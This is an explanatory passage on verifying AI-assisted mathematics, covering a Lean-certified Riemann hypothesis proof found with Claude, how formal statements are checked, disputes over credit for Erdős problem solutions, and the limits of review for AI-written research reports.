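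In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. His attempts to get a readable version ran to over 250,000 pages, a thousand times the length of the Kepler conjecture proof that twelve referees had spent years on. He published 17 million lines of Lean code instead. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, mathematicians would probably accept the proof once others had confirmed that the code ran, before anybody fully understood it. Traditional expert review, if it happened at all, would therefore come after acceptance.

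People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted when OpenAI announced ten earlier results with Lean certificates. This can take much less work than refereeing. The October release includes a 199-page paper proving a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, but the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's mathematical library, so there is little room for a mistake. Statements that need many new definitions take longer to check, and a reader could miss a subtle error in a definition just as they could miss any other plausible error.

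A proof assistant also can't check whether a result is new or whether earlier work is properly credited. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that the model had found solutions that were already published. He had marked the problems as open only because he didn't know of those papers. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the ten results with Lean certificates also drew complaints about academic rigour. These complaints concerned research conduct, and the certificates remain valid.

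Most research has no formal statement for a computer to prove. A program can recalculate a p-value or look up a reference, but it can't certify that a drug works or that a new AI system is safe to release. An expert who approves an AI-written report on such a question has to rely on reading it, examining the data and repeating some of the work. Of these methods, reading alone is the one with a poor record of catching errors.
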